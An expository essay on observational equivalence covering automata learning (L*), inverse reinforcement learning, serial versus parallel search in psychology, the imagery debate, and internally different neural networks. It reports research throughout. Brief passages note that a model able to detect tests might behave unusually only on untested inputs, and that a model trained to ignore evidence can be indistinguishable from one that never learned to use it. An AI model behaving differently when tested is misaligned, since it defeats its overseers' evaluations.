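The search can be long even when the bound is small. Suppose a lock with ten keys shows 0 until someone presses the right six digits in a row, and then shows 1. It needs only seven states, each reachable from every other. But there are a million possible codes, and each press completes at most one, so an unlucky experimenter will need about a million presses.

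### What the smallest machine leaves open

Two machines are the same up to relabelling if a one-to-one pairing of their states preserves every output and transition. Inputs and outputs can't reveal the labels, but this doesn't matter because the labels are arbitrary. The inability to distinguish states that behave alike is more serious. Calude and colleagues give the example of a machine with two states that both output 0 and never lead anywhere else. A machine with one such state behaves identically, so no experiment can distinguish the two machines.

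Their general construction merges all states that respond in the same way to every sequence of inputs. They prove that the result has the fewest states of any machine with that behaviour, and that any other machine equally small differs only in how its states are labelled. Behaviour therefore determines the smallest equivalent machine, but the actual machine may be much larger.

Inputs and outputs cannot always reveal a machine's mechanism. Consider a device that shows 1 after an even number of key presses and 0 after an odd number. It may contain a single switch that flips at each press, or it may count from 0 to 999, start again at 0, and check after each press whether the count is even. The first design has two states and the second has a thousand, but their outputs always agree. A question is identifiable if enough data of the permitted kind would settle it, so "Does this device count?"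 is not identifiable from key presses and outputs. The same data also cannot show whether the device's states are made of transistors or cogs. Similarly, neural networks that give identical outputs can differ in how they compute them.

In the counting device, 4 and 6 are different internal conditions, but no sequence of key presses can distinguish them. This conflicts with the behaviourist suggestion that a difference in internal state must show up in some possible behaviour. One could keep the suggestion by counting 4 and 6 as the same state because they play the same role, but it would then be a rule for counting states, not a claim about the device.

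### Learning a machine by asking questions

In 1987, the computer scientist Dana Angluin published a practical method for recovering the smallest machine. Her algorithm, L*, learns machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, and relies on a teacher who can answer two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a string that the proposed machine gets wrong. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) calls this combination a "minimally adequate teacher".

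The learner keeps its answers in a table. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, give a small one for a machine with the inputs a and b, where 1 means yes:

| Input so far | Answer now | Answer after one more a |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| aa | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 0 | 1 |

The learner treats inputs with the same row as leading to the same state. This table has two different rows, so the learner proposes two states. The machine starts in a state that outputs yes, and either symbol takes it to a state that outputs no. From there, *a* returns it to the first state and *b* leaves it where it is. If extending an input produces a new row, the learner adds a state. If two inputs share a row but the same next symbol leads them to different rows, it adds a column that separates them. When neither happens, it proposes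 the machine, and any counterexample starts another round.

This is much cheaper than working through a list of possible machines. According to *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (2025), a version for Moore's kind of machine needs a number of output queries of the order of

ℓn² + n log m

where n is the number of states, ℓ the number of possible inputs and m the length of the longest counterexample. The number of equivalence queries grows only in proportion to n. With 100 states and 10 inputs, the first term is 100,000.

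L* can learn the lock only if the teacher supplies the code. When the learner proposes a machine that never opens, the teacher replies with the six digits on which that proposal is wrong. Finding those digits is the hard part of the search, and it is left to whoever answers the equivalence query. Nobody outside a sealed box can answer such a query with certainty. Membership queries alone can't provide that certainty, because infinitely many machines fit any finite set of answers. In practice, as *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains, engineers replace equivalence queries with systematic testing.

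Angluin had worked out what random testing can guarantee. Suppose the learner will tolerate a machine that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, and will accept a probability δ of ending up with something worse. It can then replace its i-th equivalence query with

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random tests, rounded up. A proposal that is wrong more often than ε passes that many tests with a probability of at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities add up to no more than δ. For an error of 1% and a risk of 5%, the first check takes 369 tests.

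The guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the tests are random six-digit codes, the chance that 369 of them include the right one is about 0.04%. The learner will almost certainly conclude that the lock never opens, which is correct for 999,999 of the million codes but wrong for the one that opens it. A model that can detect tests raises a similar problem, since it may behave unusually only on inputs that the tests don't include.

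Mascherbauer and Aichernig implemented L* with a computer-checked proof that it works. They show that if every counterexample is genuine, the algorithm always finishes and returns a machine no larger than the smallest correct one. That machine is certain to be correct only if the teacher never confirms a wrong proposal. When incomplete testing leads to an error, the learned machine therefore tends to be too simple. The method is still very useful for finding faults, because engineers can test a fault suspected from the learned model on the real system. They have used learned models to find security flaws in implementations of TLS, which encrypts web traffic, and violations of the standard for SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers.

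### From choices to goals

An observer with a complete table of what a person would do in every possible situation could predict everything she does. It may seem that her goals must be somewhere in the table.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program starts with this function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Researchers want to solve the inverse problem partly so that AI systems could learn what people value by watching them.

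Most methods assume that people pursue their rewards well, perhaps with some random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the person is. They split the person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. The resulting behaviour, called a policy, is π, so that

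p(R) = π

The observer knows an agent's policy π and wants to infer its reward function R. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. For example, one planner produces π whatever the rewards are.

A choice between two drinks is enough to see the problem. A woman who is offered tea or coffee always takes tea. At least three explanations fit:

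| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the drink with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

All three explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, but they differ in what would be good for her. An assistant who wanted to order the drink she prefers would order tea if the first were true and coffee if the second were true. If the third were true, the choice wouldn't matter.

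Suppose that she must prefer either tea or coffee and that there are four possible planners: always take the drink she prefers, always take the other one, always take tea, and always take coffee. Two of the four lead her to take tea if she prefers tea, and two also do so if she prefers coffee. If an observer considers the planners equally probable, the likelihood ratio is (2/4)/(2/4) = 1, so her choice is no evidence about her preference.

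Watching her in more situations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with two familiar ambiguities. Doubling all the rewards changes nothing about what a person prefers, so it is harmless. And one situation may fit several reward functions even for a perfectly rational person, but observers can resolve that by watching what the person does in enough others. Reversing both the planner and the rewards is different, because it leaves behaviour unchanged in every situation. If −p is the planner that treats each reward as its negative, then

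(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Preferring simple hypotheses, which is how scientists reject ridiculous ones, does little to rule out the hypothesis that a woman who unfailingly gets tea wants coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any planner and reward function that fit a policy also generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. A planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are, paired with rewards of zero, takes only a few more symbols than the policy, so it is close to the simplest explanation possible. Adding a couple of minus signs to any explanation gives one with the opposite rewards that fits the same behaviour and is almost as simple.

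They also argued for a weaker claim, which they call a conjecture, that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex. Their reason is that it has to specify which of a person's habits are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Most of us call that a bias, but we don't call it a bias to pay more for chocolate that tastes better. The policy contains both patterns, with nothing to mark which one is a bias.

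Critics have replied that this argument proves too much. One could equally "explain" the history of the universe with a law whose only content is that this history happens, and nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. A sensible account of a person may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, because people may work that way. I think the critics are right that the conjecture remains open. The problem of telling a reward function from its negative is harder to dismiss. "Take the highest" and "take the lowest" are equally short instructions, so a preference for brevity gives almost no reason to choose one function over the other.

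### Which assumptions restore an answer

An observer needs some view about planners before seeing the choices. Suppose the observer of the tea drinker thinks it 85% likely that she takes the drink she prefers, and gives each of the other three planners 5%. If she prefers tea, the probability that she takes it is 85% + 5% = 90%. If she prefers coffee, the probability that she takes tea is 5% + 5% = 10%. The likelihood ratio rises from 1 to 9, although her behaviour is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting reasonably, and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

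The most common assumption is noisy rationality, on which people usually choose what they prefer and make random slips. For two drinks it amounts to

log odds of choosing tea = β × (R(tea) − R(coffee))

where β measures how reliably she acts on her preferences. If she takes tea nine times in ten, the left side is ln 9, or about 2.2. That fixes the product on the right but neither of its factors, so a strong preference with many slips looks the same as a weak one with few. The direction of the preference follows only if β is positive, which is the assumption that she isn't perversely working against herself.

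Smolin and Wilder's method for recovering a language model's degree of belief has the same mirror-image ambiguity. Because logit(1 − z) = −logit(z), replacing every belief z with 1 − z and every β with −β leaves all the yes-or-no predictions unchanged. Only the assumption that a stronger belief makes a yes more likely rules out the reversed solution.

The assumption of noisy rationality fails when people repeat the same mistakes. Under it, a man who tries to give up smoking every January and fails every February appears to want to smoke for eleven months of the year. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore built particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred the biases and preferences together. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019) made weaker assumptions, using a planner that starts close to noisy rationality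 and adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this a promising first attempt. The method still needs that starting point, because an unrestricted planner could also fit the behaviour by reversing the agent's preferences and acting against them.

People constantly infer one another's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that people who agree share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. That seems plausible, and it explains why the tea drinker's goal looks so easy to infer. It also suggests caution about subjects to whom those assumptions may not apply, because an observer will feel just as confident when judging those subjects.

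Armstrong and Mindermann's last example is a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but he has been betting as if he has them. Alice calls, which is consistent with two explanations: she may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confident manner. If Alice were a program, reading her code might show which estimate she used, as long as the names in the code meant what they seemed to mean. With a human Alice, it would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards and knows that she would win. If she is at all competent at getting what she wants, she will call if she wants the money and fold if she wants Bob to win.

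## Can a better experiment separate mechanisms that look alike?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how people search their memory, and they have looked for experiments as revealing as Alice's second hand of poker. Someone who has memorised a few digits and is asked whether 7 was one of them may compare the 7 with each digit in turn (serial search) or with all of them at once (parallel search). An observer sees only the answer and how long it took.

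### Sternberg's straight line

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed students a random series of one to six digits. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if it had been in the series and another if it had not. The eight students whose data he reported pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so he could concentrate on how fast they responded.

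Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the average response time, and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages. A second experiment, in which students used the same set of digits for many trials, gave almost the same slope. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one by one, at 25 to 30 per second. That is about four times as fast as people can say digits silently.

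Sternberg also concluded that the search continues after it has found the digit. If it stopped there, it would need (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average to find a digit in a series of s, but all s comparisons to establish that one was missing. The line for "yes" answers would then be half as steep as the line for "no" answers, but the two were about equally steep. He suggested that checking for a match might itself be slow, so checking only once, after all the comparisons, could save time.

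Sternberg knew that some parallel searches also take longer when there are more items to search. If all the comparisons start together and their durations vary, a "no" response can't be given until the slowest comparison finishes, and the slowest of six will usually take longer than the slowest of two. But if the durations are independent, the average can rise only so steeply, and his average response times rose more steeply than that. Townsend (1990) says in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that this work did much to convince cognitive scientists that a rising straight line means serial processing.

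### A parallel search with the same times

A short calculation shows that it doesn't. Suppose a comparison takes 40 ms on average and its duration is exponentially distributed, so its chance of finishing in the next millisecond is the same however long it has already lasted. A serial search through four digits then has four such stages and takes 160 ms on average.

Now suppose that the search is parallel but has a fixed capacity, which the unfinished comparisons share equally. With four under way, each runs at a quarter of full speed and would take 160 ms on average. Any of the four may finish first, however, so the first finish comes after only 40 ms on average. The other three then get a third of the capacity each, and the next finish comes after another 40 ms. In general, when k comparisons are unfinished, the rate at which one of them finishes is

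k × 1/(40k) = 1/40 per millisecond

whatever k is. The whole search again consists of four independent exponential stages of 40 ms each. The distribution of total times is therefore the same as for the serial search, not just the average, and no quantity of data on total times from this task could separate the two.

The parallel search that Sternberg ruled out has no capacity limit, so every comparison runs at full speed however many there are. If comparison times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 40 ms, the slowest of n comparisons takes 40 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ms on average.

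| Digits in memory | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, no capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 120 ms | 73 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |

The last column flattens out, and slower comparisons would make it steeper but not straight. Sternberg was right to reject this kind of parallel search. But within a few years several psychologists, including Townsend, noticed that parallel searches with limited capacity could also produce the straight line he found. The line is good evidence that capacity is limited, but it doesn't show whether the limit comes from checking items one at a time. A flat line is more informative, because a serial search can hardly check more items without taking longer.

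In 1990, Townsend complained that many researchers still inferred serial processing from a rising line, sometimes because it seemed the simpler explanation. He thought simplicity was too hard to measure to justify that inference. When practice makes a rising line nearly flat, for instance, it may be simpler to suppose that a parallel process has gained capacity than that a serial process has become parallel. He also worried that when nobody contests a convention, "the 'as if serial' becomes 'the serial.'"

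### Slowing two parts of a task

Townsend recommended several experiments that better separate such mechanisms, and the most widely applicable varies two factors at once. Suppose a task has two parts, such as checking the left and right halves of a display. The experimenter finds one factor that slows only the first part, perhaps dimming the left half, and another that slows only the second. People then do the task with neither part slowed, with each slowed alone, and with both slowed.

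If the parts run one after the other, the two delays add up. If they run in parallel and both have to finish, the combined delay is smaller than the sum because the delays partly overlap. If they run in parallel and the first to finish triggers the response, the combined delay is larger than the sum, because slowing one part has little effect while the other can still finish quickly, but slowing both delays the response.

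These averages assume independent exponential durations of 100 ms for a normal part and 200 ms for a slowed one:

| | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed | Twice the single delay | Actual combined delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 200 ms | 300 ms | 400 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Parallel, both must finish | 150 ms | 233 ms | 300 ms | 167 ms | 150 ms |
| Parallel, first to finish | 50 ms | 67 ms | 100 ms | 33 ms | 50 ms |

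The method assumes selective influence, meaning that each factor affects only the duration of its own part. If dimming the left half also distracts people from the right half, the pattern of delays may be poor evidence of how the parts are arranged. Each factor also has to cause a definite delay by itself, and the experiment has to be large enough to detect a difference between the combined delay and the sum of the separate delays. Townsend noted that many studies had found delays that added up, but that some of them may have been too weak to detect such a difference.

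The parallel search with shared capacity violates selective influence. When the left half takes longer, it keeps using capacity that would otherwise have gone to the right half, so the right half may finish later too. The total work is the same whatever order the system does it in, so 50 ms of extra work on each half always adds 100 ms to the total time. This search would therefore also look serial in the factorial experiment.

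### Separating the twins

Townsend's "parallel-serial tester" can distinguish even these two searches, as long as one pattern takes longer to recognise than another. A person looks at two positions, each of which holds pattern A or pattern B, and does three tasks. In the first, one position holds A and the other holds B, and the person says which holds A. In the second, the person says whether both patterns are A, and in the third, whether at least one is. The person responds as soon as the patterns recognised so far determine the answer.

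Suppose that recognising an A takes 40 ms on average and recognising a B takes 120 ms. In the first task, a serial searcher needs to check only one position. That position holds the A in one arrangement and the B in the other, so the average times for the two arrangements add up to 40 + 120 = 160 ms. In the second task, the searcher can respond to a display of two Bs after recognising one of them, which takes 120 ms on average. In the third, the searcher can respond to a display of two As after recognising one of them, which takes 40 ms. These two times also add up to 160 ms.

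A parallel searcher with shared capacity works on both positions at half speed, so an A takes 80 ms and a B takes 240 ms. If the durations are exponentially distributed, the first of the two finishes after 60 ms on average, so the two arrangements in the first task add up to 120 ms. A display of two Bs still takes 120 ms and a display of two As still takes 40 ms, which add up to 160 ms. The two sums no longer match, although the same two mechanisms gave identical times in Sternberg's task.

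The tester relies on its own assumptions, mainly that people work the same way in all three tasks. In the few experiments that had used it by 1990, people seemed to process complicated patterns serially, and there were signs that they could process simple ones in parallel.

Experimenters can also fill a display with targets and ask people to respond as soon as they find one. Extra targets should make no difference to a serial search, but they should speed up any parallel search with unlimited capacity and many with limited capacity. Another method is to show five letters together for 200 ms, then one at a time for 200 ms each. A serial process has only about 40 ms for each letter when they appear together, so accuracy should be lower than when they appear one at a time. Townsend reported that experiments of both kinds had mostly favoured parallel processing.

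Interrupting a process can also help show whether it is parallel or serial, because a parallel process may leave several items half finished, while a serial one leaves at most one. But a process that keeps switching between unfinished items would also leave several, and Townsend's methods could not distinguish it from a parallel one. He advised researchers to combine methods, since each rests on different assumptions, and warned that the answer might hold only for the task they had tested. One could not expect much more, because Moore proved that no finite experiment rules out every rival.

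### Pictures and descriptions

Another dispute of the 1970s concerned what happens when people picture something in their minds. Some psychologists thought the mind stores and manipulates something like a picture, while others thought it uses propositions, abstract statements such as "the vertical line meets the curve at the top." Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could decide between the two views.

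His main example was an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. They take longer the further the letter is from upright, as if they were turning a picture of it in their heads. A picture theorist can explain these times by supposing that the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates it in small steps. A propositional theorist can also explain them, by supposing that the mind holds a list of the letter's lines and angles, including its tilt, and changes only the tilt in equally small steps.

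The picture theorists Kosslyn and Pomerantz objected that nothing about a list requires the change to be gradual. With a list, they argued, turning a letter upside down should be especially easy, since left becomes right and up becomes down. Anderson replied that nothing about a picture requires gradual change either. A computer can rotate a grid by 180 degrees in one step as easily as by 10. In both theories, the small steps are an extra assumption about the process.

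He then gave a general proof. Suppose that one theory has a process E that turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, a process T that transforms the representation, and a process D that turns the result into a response. A rival theory has different representations, but a function f translates each of the first theory's representations into one of the rival's, and f⁻¹ translates it back. The rival can then use these processes, which apply from right to left:

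- E* = f E
- T* = f T f⁻¹
- D* = D f⁻¹

Each translation meets its reverse and cancels out, so the response is the same:

D* T* E*(S) = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E(S) = D T E(S)

The proof requires a translation that preserves every distinction the first theory makes and that a computer could carry out in both directions. To also match response times, each step of the rival has to take as long as the corresponding step of the original, even if the rival's step includes two translations. Anderson assumed that the rival's processes were fast enough, because too little was known about the brain to rule this out. He added that a rival can often do without the translations, for example by just changing the letter's angle.

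A change in the process can compensate for a change in the representation, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards. Anderson still thought that physiological evidence could in principle settle which combination is correct, and that simplicity and efficiency might at least show whether the mind uses one kind of representation or several. An experiment can also refute a complete theory and all its exact equivalents.

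In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem did not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. He rejected the assumption that a reversible function connects the states of competing theories. He also denied that propositional theories are as credible as image theories merely because they can accommodate the same data, and he argued that different representations can produce qualitatively different performance.

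For example, a telephone directory sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same information, but a clerk with the first can find Mrs Jones's number quickly and will take much longer to find whose number is 555-4471. Anderson's construction would make this clerk as fast as if he had the second directory by letting him re-sort the whole book instantly. That is enough to prove that an equivalent theory exists, but it is a poor reason to believe the theory. If psychologists had independent evidence of how fast such processes can run, response times could favour one representation over another. Anderson accepted that justified restrictions of this kind might make it possible to identify the representation, but he saw no compelling ones in 1978.

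Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) used experiments to defend image theories against more specific rival explanations. In one, people memorised a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, then pictured the map and focused on one object. When they heard the name of another object, they scanned across the image to it. Scanning took longer when the objects were further apart. Another group also pictured the map and focused on an object, but only had to say whether the second object was on the map, which they could do without consulting the image. Distance had no effect on their response times. This result makes it hard to argue that the delay came from a list of facts that people consult whether or not they scan an image.

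They also tested a suggestion that Anderson had discussed. People take longer to find a detail when they picture an animal as small, and a propositional theorist can say that a small image makes them call up fewer facts about the animal. If so, the facts they associate most closely with the animal should come first. People associate cats more closely with claws than with heads, and without instructions to use an image, they were quicker to confirm that cats have claws than that cats have heads. But when they looked for the feature on an image, they found the head sooner.

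These experiments are strong evidence against the propositional theories they tested. A defender of those theories could still add distances to the list, or sort it by size when people use imagery. Kosslyn and colleagues called such repairs ad hoc and pointed out that the rival theories had not led to new predictions. Anderson thought researchers should usually change a theory that fails to predict a result, and abandon it only when another explains the data much more simply. By that standard, the results favoured image theories but did not settle the question. Townsend's methods are better at separating mechanisms because they compare them under stated restrictions, such as selective influence, whereas Anderson's proof lets the rival theory adjust its processes freely.

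### How many inputs to alter

People who test AI systems often change an input and check whether the output changes. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) works out how many such changes it takes to find out which inputs a system uses. Its example is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts pictures or video, which has to report the speed of a droplet falling past a ruler. A correct answer depends on three inputs: the distance the droplet moves in pixels, the number of millimetres per pixel according to the ruler, and the frame rate stated in the prompt.

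They suppose that the answer is a constant multiplied by a power of each input:

answer = κ × pixels^θ₁ × scale^θ₂ × frame rate^θ₃

An exponent of 0 means that the model ignores that input, and a correct method has an exponent of 1 for all three. On a logarithmic scale, each alteration gives one linear equation:

log(change in answer) = θ₁ log(change in pixels) + θ₂ log(change in scale) + θ₃ log(change in frame rate)

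Solving for three unknown exponents requires three independent equations. In general, a system with n inputs requires at least n alterations, none of which is equivalent to a combination of the others. Mathematicians call this a rank condition.

Three alterations are enough. The researchers can relabel the ruler so that each mark stands for twice the length. They can enlarge the whole picture, including the ruler, which doubles the pixels and halves the millimetres per pixel. They can also double the stated frame rate.

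| Inputs the model uses | Answer after relabelling the ruler | After enlarging the picture | After doubling the frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | doubles | unchanged | doubles |
| All but the ruler | unchanged | doubles | doubles |
| All but the frame rate | doubles | unchanged | unchanged |
| None | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Relabelling the ruler, even by a factor of 100, cannot distinguish a model that ignores only the ruler from one that ignores everything, because neither would change its answer. Enlarging the picture does distinguish them. But the two alterations together cannot show whether a model that reads the ruler correctly also uses the frame rate.

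The condition holds only for systems that follow the formula. Khanbayov and colleagues made all three alterations with one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its reported speed fell to about 0.8 of the original on average both when they halved the ruler's scale and when they doubled it, which no single exponent can produce. The model was outside the family that the theorem covers, so even a complete set of alterations did not recover its exponents.

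The researchers also calculated that a model could be right at most a third of the time without using the ruler, because the true scale, half of it and double it appeared equally often. A model could reach that rate by always naming the same one of these values. The three models they tested gave one correct reading in 726 between them. Most of their answers were round numbers such as 1 millimetre per mark, when the marks were a sixteenth of an inch apart.

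Then they instructed each of the three models to report a fixed speed and the true scale, whatever the video showed. All three did so every time. Because the fixed answer was right for one of the three versions, their score on the ruler rose to exactly a third, even though they had been instructed to ignore the evidence.

A model that never learned to read rulers has an exponent of 0 for the ruler, and so does a model trained to ignore them. If the two are otherwise alike, they respond identically however the three inputs are changed, so an experimenter cannot tell from the record which is which. The experimenter might be able to separate them if the trained model ignored rulers only in certain circumstances, but those circumstances would be a fourth input, which the experimenter would have to know to change.

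## Do neural networks that behave alike compute alike?

Researchers can inspect the internals of a neural network, so they can check directly whether two networks that behave alike also work alike. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws the picture. The picture is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour at that resolution, which would be infeasible to obtain for a language model.

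### The same skull drawn twice

One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the ones they liked from a set of 15, and the site offered mutated copies of the networks that drew them. Visitors didn't need a target in mind, and the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained the other network by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They gave it the same layout of neurons as the bred network but started it with random weights. After 100,000 rounds of training to match the finished skull, it produced a picture that looks identical to the original.

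The researchers also drew a picture of each neuron's activation at every pixel. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the layers contain irregular patterns, and the two halves of the face match only in the final output.

They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the face kept its shape. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and almost always broke its symmetry. One would expect this if the bred network uses the same weights for both halves of the face, so that changing one half changes the other, while the trained network draws each half separately. The networks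 that drew a butterfly and an apple differed in the same way, and one weight in the bred apple network swung the stem from side to side.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network does one job in several unconnected places, and entangled because jobs that should be independent interfere with one another. The researchers considered whether the network might have an underlying order spread across combinations of neurons. Regrouping the activations by their main patterns of variation made it look only slightly tidier. Changing weights in random combinations still distorted the trained network's skull, while the bred network's skull still changed in orderly ways. Networks with a more conventional type of neuron were also fractured.

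This is convincing evidence that these particular networks work differently, but it is less clear why. Besides being produced without gradient descent, the bred network grew from a small one, and people chose its ancestors. Breeders also saw only mutated copies, so a network that most mutations ruined would probably have died out. That selection may partly explain the bred network's orderly response to changes. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks towards a finished Picbreeder image. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, which suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the training algorithm.

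### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured in the same way. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in each of three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. The researchers take such failures as hints that a model has separate procedures for what should be one skill.

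These examples are weak evidence, because other faults could produce them. A model with a single procedure for replacing items might still change a word it was told to leave alone, to keep the new sentence grammatical. Success doesn't count for much against the hypothesis either. GPT-4 added the animals correctly, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it might have unified its arithmetic or might only have covered more cases. The answers alone can't show which of these happened, as the example of the skulls illustrates.

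Better evidence comes from examining a model's internal workings. A model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board using many narrow rules, some of which applied to just a few squares. This makes fracture in larger models plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper about a toy domain, and they allow that training on many skulls instead of one might lead a network to discover that skulls are symmetrical, or might only produce more fracture with fewer errors.

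### Does the order of training leave a trace?

Mutlu (2026) found in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* that networks can differ internally even when only the order of their training differs. Mutlu trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

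Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates to the weights. To compare their insides, Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two networks agree about which images resemble which, and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. The history score for a pair is

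history score = 1 − (CKA at one layer + CKA at a later layer)/2

The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139 (range 0.103 to 0.212), and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3.1% of images on average. More training on the shared images didn't remove the difference. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates. Mutlu also tried a version in which both early lessons contained all ten digits, upright in one and turned 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and their average history score was 0.162.

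A disagreement of 3.1% is large for networks this accurate. After 10,000 updates, each network got about 1.5% of the test images wrong, so the two must have made many of their mistakes on different images. Although similarly accurate, they were not observationally equivalent, because an experimenter could have told them apart by comparing their answers image by image. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the order of the lessons and how much would follow from any small change in training. The history score for two networks that had the same lessons in the same order, but with the images shuffled differently, would help separate these effects.

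### Which internal differences leave the output alone

For one simple kind of network, there is an exact answer to the question of how much the inside can vary. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights that do nothing but multiply and add. If x is the input, W₁ the first layer of weights and W₂ the second, then the hidden layer between them has the activations W₁x, and the output is

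y = W₂W₁x

Now re-encode the hidden layer with any reversible transformation Q, and let the second layer undo it:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The transformation cancels out, as the translations did in Anderson's proof about pictures and propositions. With a single hidden neuron, Q is a number. For example, a network with weights 2 and 3 and one with weights 60 and 0.1 both multiply their input by 6.

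Braun and colleagues proved that networks that fit the same training data as well as possible can differ in three other ways. The hidden layer can carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer ignores it or cancels its effect. The first layer can respond in any way to kinds of input that never occur in the training data, and the second layer can respond in any way to hidden patterns that never occur there. The last two differences don't affect answers on the training data, but they may make the networks disagree on new inputs.

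The researchers showed how loose these limits are using a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights that made its hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant, and the network still gave the right answers. They also made the hidden activations of a more realistic digit-recognising network form two elephants without changing how it classified any of its training images.

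In solutions that keep the hidden activations and the second layer of weights as small as possible overall, the task completely determines which items the hidden layer represents as similar. Braun and colleagues proved that these solutions also best withstand random errors in the weights. The one-neuron networks show why, since adding 0.1 to the second weight turns 2 × 3 = 6 into 2 × 3.1 = 6.2, but turns 60 × 0.1 = 6 into 60 × 0.2 = 12. Neither tolerance of noisy inputs nor accuracy on new data favours the task-determined solutions in the same way. Changing the weights also revealed the difference between the two skull networks.

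### A network with loops and its twin without

Two networks can also differ in integrated information (φ), a property that some people consider important in itself. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a pair in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states would be lost if the system were cut where that does the least damage. Integrated information theory, which is controversial, identifies φ with consciousness.

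The first network is recurrent, meaning its connections form loops. It has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit receives input from the other three and should come on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule between 78% and 85% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads its state two steps later.

Over two steps, unit 1's starting state affects the result by three routes, and each other unit's starting state affects it by two. Only whether the number of routes is odd or even matters, so two routes cancel out and three have the same effect as one. Without noise, the output would therefore equal the input, but with noise it does so 57.8% of the time, whatever the starting states of the other units.

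The second network is feed-forward, meaning that it has no loops. It is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the unit before it, with a reliability of 69.7%. After two copies, the output equals the input if both copies were right or both were wrong:

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578

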